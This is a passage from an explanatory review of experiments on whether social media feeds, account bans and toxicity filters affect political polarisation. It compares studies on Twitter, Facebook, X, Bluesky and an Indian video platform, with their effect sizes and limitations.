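Loosening rules may not simply reverse the effects of a ban, partly because people who built a new community elsewhere may not come back. The explanations for the Reddit results also lead to different predictions. If bans work mainly by removing a meeting place, restoring accounts should mostly bring back posts from the users who return. If bans work by changing what people consider normal, slurs should also become more common among users who were never suspended.

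Looser rules can also drive other people away. Buntain and Snegovaya note that X has lost a significant share of its liberal-leaning audience. If the people who left were politer than average, abuse per post would rise even if those who stayed became no ruder. To tell whether individual users became ruder, researchers would therefore have to follow the same users through the change, including those who left.

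Finding a comparison group for a rule change is harder than it was for the Reddit bans, because a new rule usually applies to everyone on the platform at once. Buntain and Snegovaya had the same problem in 2021, so they used Reddit as their comparison. Data has also become harder to get. Twitter closed the service they had used to collect tweets, and in 2023 Reddit cut off the public access that had supplied the archive most of these studies used.

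Counting hateful posts would answer only part of the question. More abuse on a platform could make people dislike their opponents more, or put them off their own side's loudest supporters. To find out which, researchers would need to ask the same people how warmly they feel towards each party before and after the rules change, and record what each person saw in between.

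## Does seeing mostly like-minded content make people more polarised?

The studies of bans recorded what people posted and linked to, but not whether they came to feel differently about their opponents. To measure this, other researchers have changed what people see on social media and then surveyed them. Most of these experiments altered the political mix of a feed or turned off its personalisation, so they test whether people's attitudes would polarise if a filter narrowed what they see, separately from whether filters do narrow it.

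### Paying people to follow the other side

If echo chambers polarise people, hearing from opponents should make their views more moderate. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, with 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017, they offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. Republicans got an account that retweeted 24 messages a day from liberal politicians, commentators, media and non-profit groups, and Democrats got a conservative equivalent. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets.

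Republicans moved 0.12 points to the right on a seven-point scale of policy views, or about 0.11 standard deviations, compared with Republicans who got no offer. The reported test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.21 points. The estimate for Democrats was 0.02 points to the left, with an interval from 0.07 points left to 0.03 points right, so they may not have moved at all.

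These averages include people who turned the offer down. For the 53 Republicans who answered all the weekly questions correctly, Bail and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.60 points, and they note that the effect grows with compliance. But their method would produce this pattern almost automatically. They assume that the offer affected only people who reached a given level of compliance, so they divide the same overall effect by a smaller share of the group as that level rises. The 53 were about 17% of the Republicans who got the offer, and dividing the overall effect of 0.12 by 0.17 gives about 0.7. The larger figure is not separate evidence that reading more tweets had a stronger effect.

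The difference between the parties is also uncertain. Republicans moved away from the centre by about 0.10 points more than Democrats did, but the margin of error on that difference is about the same size.

Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the backfire. Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to hearing from more women and members of ethnic minorities. They may also have disliked the politicians and campaigners themselves, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters.

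### Offering a subscription to opposing news

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) tested a gentler change and found a more encouraging result. In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users through advertisements. He invited one group to subscribe to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, and another to subscribe to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. A control group received no invitation. Participants were not paid to read the news, and Facebook's algorithm determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

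According to Levy's 2024 slides, 48% of people offered opposing outlets subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered like-minded outlets. Some participants also let Levy record their feeds. Over two weeks, people in the control group saw fewer than three posts from opposing outlets and 23 from like-minded ones. The offer of opposing outlets added about 31 posts from such outlets to a person's feed, and the offer of like-minded outlets added about 64.

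About two months later, Levy asked participants how they felt about the parties. People offered opposing outlets scored 0.033 standard deviations lower on an index of affective polarisation than people offered like-minded ones (95% interval about 0.01 to 0.06). On the feeling thermometer, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other was 0.58 degrees narrower, which is tiny compared with the average starting gap of about 50 degrees.

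Comparing each group with the control group is more informative about echo chambers. Opposing outlets lowered polarisation by 0.028 standard deviations, while like-minded outlets raised it by only 0.005, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.03. Extra like-minded news therefore had no detectable effect, even though people saw far more of it, possibly because they already saw eight times as many posts from like-minded outlets as from opposing ones, and a few dozen more added little that was new. These comparisons are less reliable than the one between the two offers, because people in the control group were slightly more likely to answer the final survey. If the pattern is real, a filter would increase polarisation more by removing opposing posts than by showing more like-minded ones.

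Opinions on the issues did not change. On an index of 20 questions about current affairs, people given the conservative offer and people given the liberal offer differed by 0.005 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.005 to 0.015.

Why would people feel less hostile to a party without coming to agree with it? In a working paper from 2019, Levy suggests that they may have learned the reasons behind its position. In Levy's model, a person's opinion is a weighted sum of beliefs:

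opinion = Σ (weight of a consideration × belief about it)

Each party weighs the considerations differently. People think a party should reach a certain conclusion, given its own priorities and the facts as they see them, and they dislike the party when its actual position is far from that conclusion.

Suppose a carbon tax cuts emissions but may raise electricity prices, and only these two effects matter. A Democrat gives emissions a weight of 0.9 and prices 0.1, while Republicans do the reverse. The Democrat believes the tax is good for emissions (+1) and makes no difference to prices (0). Her opinion is therefore 0.9, and she thinks even someone with Republican priorities should be mildly in favour, at 0.1. The actual Republican position of −0.8 looks unreasonable to her. Then she reads in a conservative newspaper that the tax would raise prices a lot (−1). Her opinion falls only slightly,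 to 0.8, but someone with Republican priorities should now arrive at −0.8, which matches the Republicans' actual position. She still disagrees with them but can see why they oppose the tax.

The individual survey questions fit this account fairly well. Opposing outlets most clearly affected how difficult people found it to see things from the other party's point of view, but had no clear effect on whether people thought that party had good ideas. The outlets also made people feel better about the opposing party without making them feel worse about their own.

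In Levy's control group, only 17% of the Facebook posts from partisan outlets came from the opposing side. Levy calculates that raising this to 50% would narrow the thermometer gap by 3.94 degrees, slightly more than the lowest estimate of how much the gap widened between 1996 and 2016. But the standard errors imply an interval from a widening of about 1 degree to a narrowing of about 9, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

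In the experiment, an algorithm also narrowed what people saw. Each subscription to a like-minded outlet supplied about 1.4% of the posts in a person's feed, compared with about 1.0% for an opposing outlet. This difference accounted for 40% of the gap in exposure between the two groups, and people's choice of subscriptions accounted for 27%. Most of the rest came from these factors acting together. This is a filter bubble in Pariser's sense, which a toxicity filter would not create on its own.

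### Why did only one experiment backfire?

The two results could both be true, because they concern different kinds of polarisation. Bail and colleagues found a change in policy views (ideological polarisation), while Levy found a change in hostility. A person could become more conservative and less hostile to Democrats at the same time.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Levy also measured opinions and found no backlash. The sources probably matter. Levy's participants got ordinary news from large outlets, which also covered business and entertainment, and knew which outlets they were subscribing to. Bail and colleagues paid people to follow an account without telling them that it would send them two dozen messages a day from the other side's politicians and activists.

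Chance may also partly explain the backfire, which was found among 542 Republicans, whereas more than 17,000 people answered Levy's final survey. Levy's larger study deserves more weight, but it tested exposure to mainstream news rather than to a feed full of campaigners.

### Cutting like-minded content by a third

Neither experiment took like-minded posts away. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They worked with Meta, which could not block the results. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook demoted every post that 23,377 American adults would see from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, including posts that weren't about politics.

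Like-minded content fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw. On a typical day, people saw 92 like-minded posts instead of 143. The share from neutral sources rose from 25.6% to 35.9%, a larger increase than for opposing sources, whose share rose from 20.7% to 27.9%.

Seeing less like-minded content hardly changed people's attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues surveyed participants after the election on eight main measures, including affective polarisation, extreme ideology and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. The eighth estimate, 0.056, was for how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology. It suggests slightly stronger partisanship among people who saw less like-minded content, but it is imprecise and not statistically significant.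 The researchers also found no significant effect in any of 272 comparisons between subgroups.

A limit of 0.12 would not rule out an effect the size of Levy's, which was 0.03. For affective polarisation, however, the experiment could detect an effect as small as 0.019 in its sample, so it would probably have detected one of that size. The two findings are compatible because Levy added news from the other side, whereas most of the new content in this experiment came from neutral sources.

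The experiment also changed political reading less than the headline figure suggests. For the median Facebook user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed, and 55% of those came from like-minded sources. Someone who sees 267 posts a day would therefore see about ten like-minded political posts, and the experiment would have removed three or four of them. Participants also reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts that remained.

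Even so, the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues changed the political mix far more than a toxicity filter is likely to. They shifted the like-minded share of feeds by 17.5 percentage points and found no effect on polarisation. In the study by Habibi and colleagues, Perspective removed about 3% of political tweets at the commonly used threshold of 0.8. If a filter removed three posts from a feed with 50 from each side, and all three came from opponents, the like-minded share would rise from 50% to 51.5%.

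The researchers acknowledge a weakness in that comparison. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and an increase might polarise people more than a reduction depolarises them. Someone who has spent years among like-minded people may not become less polarised after three months of seeing less of their content.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, argues in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that Facebook had already sharply reduced the amount of partisan content in circulation before the 2020 experiments. The comparison was still fair, since both groups used the same calmer platform, but the experiment may not show much about the effect of like-minded content when a platform lets the angriest material spread. Facebook's measures evidently did not remove like-minded content in general, because its share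 in the control group stayed at 53.7%. But if a small amount of inflammatory material causes most of the harm, much of that material might have been gone before the experiment started.

### Turning personalisation off

Another way to test for filter bubbles is to stop an algorithm from choosing what people see. As part of the same project, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that the chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation between two weeks and three months after the start. Cunningham puts the effect in three of the 2020 experiments at less than 0.03 standard deviations.

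Milli and colleagues got a different result on Twitter by asking users about individual tweets. Users felt better about their own side and worse about the other after reading tweets picked by the platform's algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological timeline. Both findings could be right, because a nasty tweet may annoy someone for a minute without changing what they say about the other party in a survey a month later. Being asked about each tweet may also have led people to think about politics when they would otherwise have scrolled on.

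Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched users of X, formerly Twitter, between the algorithmic and the chronological feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found mixed results for political opinions but no change in affective polarisation. Levy found the reverse, with hostility changing but not opinions. A feed can apparently influence what people think about issues without affecting how warmly they feel towards the parties, so an experiment that measures only one can miss a real effect on the other.

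A chronological feed still depends on whom people follow, so someone with only conservative friends will still see conservative posts. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) removed this influence too. The experiment took place on an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, which the paper calls TipTop and which has about 200 million users. Two million randomly chosen users saw random posts instead of a personalised feed, while 6 million others kept the usual algorithm. Unlike the participants in the Meta experiments, these users did not volunteer, so the results do not depend on who chooses to take part in research.

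Kalra focused on political posts that Perspective rated as toxic, most importantly attacks on India's Muslim minority. Over a month, people with a random feed saw 27% fewer of these posts. They spent 35% less time on the platform and viewed 14% fewer posts of all kinds, so about half of the reduction in toxic posts came from people viewing fewer posts overall.

The effect of the random feed depended on what people had seen before. Those who had seen the most toxic content, 38 posts a month, saw 49% less of it. Those who had seen the least went from 10 posts a month to 13, because the random feed gave everyone roughly the average amount and the old algorithm had been showing them less than that.

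People given the new mix of posts became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and those whose feeds changed the most moved to other apps. In a later survey of more than 8,000 users, Kalra did not detect a difference in political attitudes between the two groups.

The survey could rule out changes of 5 percentage points, but not an effect as small as the one Levy found. Levy's effect of 0.033 standard deviations would be a change of less than 2 points in a yes-or-no answer, because the standard deviation of such an answer is at most 50 points.

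### Making the feed more like-minded, or less

Levy offered people like-minded outlets, which added agreeable news to their real feeds. Other researchers have run short tests of like-minded content on simulated platforms. Stray and colleagues cite one by Liu and colleagues (2025), which found that short-term exposure to YouTube recommendations mimicking a filter bubble had limited effects on polarisation. Stray and colleagues caution that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to real ones.

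University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports another such experiment, which did find an effect. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts. The researchers then asked 1,000 other people for their beliefs on six topics, showed them feeds of three posts and asked again. Feeds of posts that a participant's own political side had approved led to more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other feed, including a random one. Participants nevertheless found these posts more insightful.

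This is the most direct evidence here that like-minded content can polarise people, but participants stated their beliefs right after reading, and it is much easier to move beliefs apart for a few minutes than to keep them apart. Participants also read three arguments on a topic they had just been asked about, whereas a real feed would scatter those arguments among many unrelated posts, such as holiday photos.

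Stray and colleagues tried the opposite on real platforms, and for longer. A browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in the United States from September 2024 to February 2025. The study had 9,386 participants, whom the researchers assigned to their usual feed or to one of five alternatives. Three of these changed the political material people saw:

- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.
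- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took a position that people would not expect of them.

*Add News* reduced affective polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations. The estimates for the other two were also reductions, but they were not statistically significant. Across all five feeds, including those that ranked posts by how constructive or hostile they were, the reduction was 0.027 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees on the thermometer. Participants became warmer towards the other side but cooler towards their own. It is unclear why *Add News* reduced polarisation, since it did not improve participants' knowledge of the news. Its users also reported worse experiences on the platforms.

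The table compares the five experiments that changed real feeds and for which sizes are available. "SD" stands for standard deviations.

| Experiment | People surveyed | Length | Change in the feed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 542 Republicans, 697 Democrats | 1 month | 24 opposing tweets a day | Republicans 0.12 points more conservative (0.03 to 0.21); Democrats 0.02 points more liberal (−0.03 to 0.07) |
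| Levy | About 17,000 | 2 months | Opposing instead of like-minded outlets | 0.033 SD less affective polarisation (0.01 to 0.06) |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | 3 months | Like-minded share down from 53.7% to 36.2% | None detected; 0.12 SD or more excluded |
| Kalra | Over 8,000 | At least 1 month | Random posts; toxic views down 27% | None detected; 5 percentage points excluded |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Five alternative feeds | 0.027 SD less affective polarisation (p < 0.05) |

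No experiment in the table found that a more like-minded feed makes people hostile, and any change in hostility from more varied content was very small.

### What could these experiments have missed?

An effect that is tiny after three months might be large after ten years. Suppose a narrower feed raises affective polarisation by 0.02 standard deviations in three months, too little for most of these experiments to detect. After ten years, the total would be 0.8 if every three months added the same amount, but still 0.02 if the effect levelled off after the first three. Stray and colleagues think the effect they measured had levelled off, because users tend to adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. But that three-month estimate is based on how people use platforms, and their feelings about a political party could well take longer to change.

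Most participants were also adults who had used social media for years and had lived through several elections. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design can't measure how Facebook had affected people before the study. They found no sign that effects differed by age or by how long people had been on Facebook, which is mildly reassuring but may not apply to a 16-year-old opening a first account. It is also hard to change anyone's mind in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, but Kalra's experiment took place in a calmer period and found no change in attitudes either.

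Facebook is a small part of what most people read, watch and talk about, so even a large change to that one platform may be a small change overall. Participants in the like-minded experiment did not noticeably turn to partisan media elsewhere to compensate. In India, by contrast, many of the people most affected by the random feed went to other apps. Stray and colleagues covered three platforms at once, but only on computers, and people mostly use social media on their phones.

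Effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes are the hardest to detect. In these experiments, participants' friends kept their old feeds and posted as before. Politicians and journalists also had no reason to write differently, because almost all of their audience still had their usual feeds. If a platform changed every feed, people might become slightly less hostile and post less hostile things, which could make others less hostile too.

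A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let e be the effect of changing one person's feed, and let m be how much a person's hostility falls when everyone else's falls by one unit. The total effect of changing all feeds is then:

total = e / (1 − m)

With e = 0.03, the total is still small at 0.06 if m = 0.5, but rises to 0.3 if m = 0.9. Nobody knows the value of m, and an experiment on scattered individuals can't estimate it. The models by Bao and Liu and by Dwork and colleagues describe effects of this kind, in which a filter changes who speaks and who stays. These effects need not all be in the same direction.

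Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media on polarisation is 10 or 20 times what the 2020 experiments could measure, allowing for longer exposure, more platforms and effects on friends and family. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, and he concludes that the experiments' results are consistent with social media having caused all of it. His figures do not quite support this, because 20 times 0.03 standard deviations is 0.6, a little over half of the growth. Even so, by his figures, the experiments do not rule out a substantial effect.

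He doubts that the effect is so large, for reasons unrelated to the experiments. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan arguments, and other countries with the same platforms have not seen a similar rise in polarisation.

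## Does hiding or demoting hostile posts raise or lower polarisation?

The experiments on like-minded content mostly changed whose posts people saw. A toxicity filter selects posts by tone, so it is more like the experiments in which researchers hid or demoted hostile posts and left people's friends and subscriptions alone. If filters create echo chambers, hiding or demoting these posts should increase polarisation, because people see fewer opposing views as well as fewer insults. But it should reduce polarisation if people dislike their opponents partly because of the insults.

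So far the evidence favours the second prediction. In two experiments, people became slightly less hostile to the other party when researchers moved hostile posts down their feeds, though in one of them the researchers also moved constructive posts up. Other researchers have hidden toxic posts from people's feeds, which is closer to what most content filters do, but they have not yet published the effect on political attitudes.

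### Filtering a feed without the platform's help

The 2020 experiments on Facebook needed Meta's cooperation, which few researchers can get. A browser extension makes this unnecessary. It is a small program that people add to their browser, and it can change a web page before they read it:

1. The user opens a social media site, which sends a batch of posts to the browser.
2. The extension sends the text of those posts to the researchers' server.
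3. A classifier on the server scores each post.
4. The extension hides posts, changes their order or adds new ones, depending on the scores.

The platform's algorithm has no record of these changes, so it can't react to them directly. It could still react if the filter changed people's behaviour, so some researchers also compare the posts the platform offers to people with and without the filter.

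Browser extensions don't work in phone apps, so participants still see unfiltered posts there, and the measured effects are probably too small. Scoring posts also takes time, and a slow feed might annoy people, so Stray and colleagues had their server wait half a second before returning any feed, including those they left unchanged.

### Six weeks without toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, recruited in July 2022, mostly through Twitter adverts that did not mention toxicity. A browser extension recorded everyone's activity for two weeks, then hid toxic posts and comments from about half of the participants for six weeks without notice. The posts below moved up to fill the gaps.

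The exact threshold is uncertain. The January 2025 draft of the paper gives 0.3, while ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a summary by one of the researchers, gives 0.2. Both are far below the commonly used 0.8, but the extension hid only 6.6% of posts and comments. This cut the average toxicity score of what people saw by 73%. The platforms offered equally toxic posts to both groups, so they did not compensate for the hidden posts.

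Hiding these posts hardly changed the mix of topics. A language model sorted the posts people saw into 26 topics, and only the shares for personal finance and for film and television changed significantly. The share of political posts stayed about the same. This is more reassuring than the uneven losses across topics that Habibi and colleagues found on Twitter, but topic shares can't show whether one side of an argument lost more posts than the other.

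People with the filter spent 9% less time on Facebook and had 27% fewer adverts in their Facebook feeds. Their time on Twitter did not change significantly. They spent almost two minutes more per day on sites without the filter, mainly other social media such as Reddit, so people may respond to a filter on one platform by moving to another that has none. Curiosity may explain why toxic posts hold people's attention. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments.

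The filter also seems to have changed what people wrote. The average toxicity of participants' own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they had written. In absolute terms the drops were small, at 0.011 and 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the Nextdoor trial by Grüning and Katsaros, by contrast, hiding offensive posts made no difference to what people wrote. This may be because there was less toxicity to hide. The Nextdoor filter hid only about one post in 1,700, compared with about one in 15 here. People also can't reply angrily to a comment they never see, so the participants may have seen fewer provocations without becoming any calmer.

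If everyone had a toxicity filter, people would also write fewer toxic posts, which would further reduce the toxicity others see. An experiment that gives the filter only to scattered individuals can't measure this effect.

None of these results concerns polarisation. In the final survey, participants reported how much they would pay to keep the extension, how toxic they found seven example posts, and how satisfied they were with their lives and moods, but the paper lists no questions about politics. The abstract that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised in May 2026 mentions no political outcome either.

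### Demoting partisan hostility on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) measured how people felt about the other party. In July and August 2024, the researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X and whose feeds were at least 5% political. The study lasted ten days, and a browser extension changed their feeds only during the last seven.

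A language model looked for eight themes in each political post:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- wanting to keep one's distance from the other side
- a biased reading of politicised facts

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. By this definition, hostile posts made up about a third of the political posts that participants saw, and about a tenth of all posts.

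In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In a second, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged feed. The table gives the effects compared with those groups, with 95% intervals in brackets. Warmth is measured on the 100-degree feeling thermometer and anger on a scale from 0 to 100.

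| | Hostile posts demoted | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved per person per day, on average | 85 | 11 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
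| Anger while using X | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

Both intervals for warmth after the study come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because the experiments had different participants and the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers predicted. If neither change to the feed had any effect, both experiments would give results at least this strong in the predicted directions only about once in 3,000 attempts.

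Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each effect is about as large as three years' growth in hostility between American parties. But they surveyed people the day after the study ended, so these effects may have faded soon afterwards. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant by the time of that survey.

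Affective polarisation is usually defined as the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other party. The researchers report warmth towards the other party but not people's own, so the thermometer result doesn't show whether the gap changed. Someone who became two degrees warmer towards both parties would have the same gap as before.

The second experiment partly supports the fear of echo chambers, because the posts that made people colder towards their opponents expressed their own side's point of view. This helps explain why cutting like-minded posts by a third had no detectable effect in the Facebook experiment. Most of those posts were not about politics, let alone hostile to the other party. A feed of like-minded posts may therefore be fairly harmless unless many of them attack opponents.

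Demoting hostile posts probably also narrowed the range of views that people saw, because opposition to working with the other party is a political opinion that people can express politely. Even so, readers' attitudes became less polarised, the opposite of what critics of filters predict.

For the same reason, the result may not apply to an ordinary toxicity filter. A calm post arguing that the other party's voters should not be allowed to choose the next president could count as hostile in this study, but a toxicity classifier might not flag it. The classifier might instead flag a furious comment about a football referee, which the study would not count as hostile. If political hostility is what polarises people, a toxicity filter will remove many posts that have no effect on polarisation and miss some that increase it.

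### Six months of reordered feeds

Stray and colleagues tested demotion for much longer and on three platforms. Two of their feeds changed only the order of posts and comments, while others added news or replaced political posts. *Uprank Bridging* moved up text that Perspective rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down text with insults, attacks on people's identity or moral outrage.

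The second feed ranked posts by a formula:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Each term combines several classifiers' scores. "Persuasion" apparently covers rhetoric such as moral outrage and scapegoating. A post with 0.6 for bridging, 0.2 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity would get 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3. A bland post with 0.3 for bridging and 0 for the other two would get the same score. A rude post could therefore keep its rank if it also told a personal story or gave reasons, whereas a filter with a toxicity threshold of 0.33 would hide it.

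Neither feed deleted any posts. On average, a post moved by about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

The feed that demoted toxic posts reduced affective polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, compared with 0.027 for all five feeds together. It also made people slightly more trusting of others in general. *Uprank Bridging*, which did not demote toxic posts, had no statistically significant effect on polarisation.

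The two feeds' effects were not statistically distinguishable from each other, so the results don't establish that demotion made the difference. Two estimates can be close together even when one is statistically significant and the other narrowly misses significance. The 0.042 is therefore the combined effect of raising constructive posts and demoting toxic ones, and the experiment can't separate their contributions.

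Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, so the comparison between them is probably fair. But the results come from people willing to keep an extension on their computer for months, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

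To measure how the feeds affected users' experience, the researchers asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen something they considered bad for the world. Answers were worse by 0.038 standard deviations across all five feeds, mainly because of the feed that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. The feed that demoted toxic posts caused no significant decline. Across all five feeds, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X.

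Comparing two studies gives little reason to expect that the small early effect of a calmer feed will keep growing. Piccardi and colleagues found a 2.1-degree change in warmth towards the other party after seven days, while Stray and colleagues found that the thermometer gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees over several months. The comparison is rough, because Piccardi and colleagues almost eliminated a type of post chosen for its political hostility, while Stray and colleagues mostly made milder changes.

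### Limiting extreme accounts on Bluesky

A small number of people write a large share of toxic posts, so a platform could demote their accounts instead of judging every post. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a test of this idea on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. In the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election.

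One feed showed the posts that people were most likely to react to, as large platforms do. Another showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", demoted people who post extremely often and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Its users came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The diversified feed showed people less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based feed, and gave them a more accurate idea of what others considered acceptable.

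These are beliefs about other people's hostility, and someone can hold them without feeling any colder towards the other party. They may still matter for polarisation, because people who think everyone on their side despises the opposition may feel pressure to agree, but that pressure doesn't necessarily change their own feelings.

The engagement-based feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. This fits the Nextdoor result better than the drop in toxicity that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found. Bluesky's users lean left, so many participants probably saw few posts from the other side on any of the three feeds.

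### A trial that hides posts and measures polarisation

One experiment should provide the missing evidence. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Social Media Toxicity and Political Attitudes*, registered it as trial AEARCTR-0013997 with the American Economic Association. It assigns people who use Facebook, X and Reddit on a computer to four groups:

| Group | Share of participants | What the extension hides |
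|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 30% | Posts and comments that Perspective scores above 0.33 |
| Toxicity and alienation | 30% | The same, plus text scoring above 0.7 for treating others as inferior or outsiders |
| Random hiding | 20% | A similar share of posts and comments, picked at random |
| No hiding | 20% | Nothing |

People might feel different simply because their feeds are shorter or have gaps. The random-hiding group controls for this, as a random-deletion comparison does in studies of text.

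Affective polarisation is one of four main outcomes, along with dehumanisation, support for partisan violence and political knowledge. The registration defines it as:

polarisation = [(warmth to own party − warmth to other party) + (comfort with friends from own party − comfort with friends from other party)] / 2

All four ratings run from 0 to 100. A person might rate their warmth towards their own party at 80 and the other party at 25, and their comfort with having friends from each party at 90 and 60. The gaps are 55 and 30, so their score is the average, 42.5. If toxicity filters polarise people, this score should rise more in the groups with a filter than in the groups without one.

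The researchers also ask participants how comfortable they would feel giving their honest opinion online about race, abortion, immigration, foreign aid and climate change. The answers could show whether seeing less abuse makes people more willing to speak. They would not fully test Bao and Liu's model, because the trial's filters change only what participants see, whereas filtering in the model also brings civil posts to a larger and partly hostile audience.

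If hiding toxic posts makes people use social media less, any change in attitudes might come from spending less time there. To help separate this effect from that of seeing less toxicity, the researchers planned a second stage that would make some control participants' feeds less engaging, for instance by slowing them down.

The registry still lists the trial as in development and gives no results. A July 2026 paper from the same experiment covers mental health but leaves political attitudes to a separate paper, which does not seem to have come out yet.

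The trial's results may not settle the question even when they arrive. The plan was to recruit about 2,500 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, but the mental health paper had usable data for only 664. By the same calculation, the smallest effect detectable with 664 people is about 0.2 standard deviations, nearly five times the effect of the demotion feed tested by Stray and colleagues. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones would allow the trial to detect somewhat smaller effects, but it could easily miss one as small as 0.04 in either direction.

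### Whose toxic posts does a filter hide?

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic posts for six weeks worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no effect, so the cause was probably the loss of toxic posts specifically.

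The researchers think the filter cut people off from others they cared about, since hostile posts often come from friends or people who share their politics. Participants with the filter reported feeling lonelier, though the researchers added that question only after the first wave had finished its main survey. Symptoms increased among Democrats and Republicans but hardly at all among independents. The result needs repeating because more than half of those who enrolled are missing from the analysis. The 2022 experiment found no significant effect on well-being, though only 384 people answered its final survey.

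The paper uses political attitudes only to describe participants before the filter started. The filter hid toxic posts, and most of the political ones with a clear affiliation came from the participant's own side.

Much of what a toxicity filter removes is abuse from the user's own side, which weakens the idea that the filter shuts people in with those who agree with them. Whether it makes a feed more or less one-sided depends on each side's share of the feed and of the hidden posts. In a feed with 70 political posts from the user's side and 30 from the other, hiding ten posts would change the like-minded share only slightly. The share would rise from 70% to about 71% if six of the ten were from the user's side, and fall to about 69% if eight were.

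It also suggests how a filter could reduce hostility without exposing anyone to new arguments. People would see fewer insults from opponents, and fewer posts in which their own side calls those opponents evil or stupid. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, adding posts of the second kind was enough to make people feel colder towards their opponents.

### Could deletion work differently from demotion?

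Hiding a post and demoting it can be almost the same for the reader. Piccardi and colleagues only moved hostile posts down, but this cut exposure to them by 91%, and most people would never have scrolled far enough to notice the difference. If seeing hostile posts makes people dislike the other party, hiding them completely should reduce that dislike at least as much as demoting them does.

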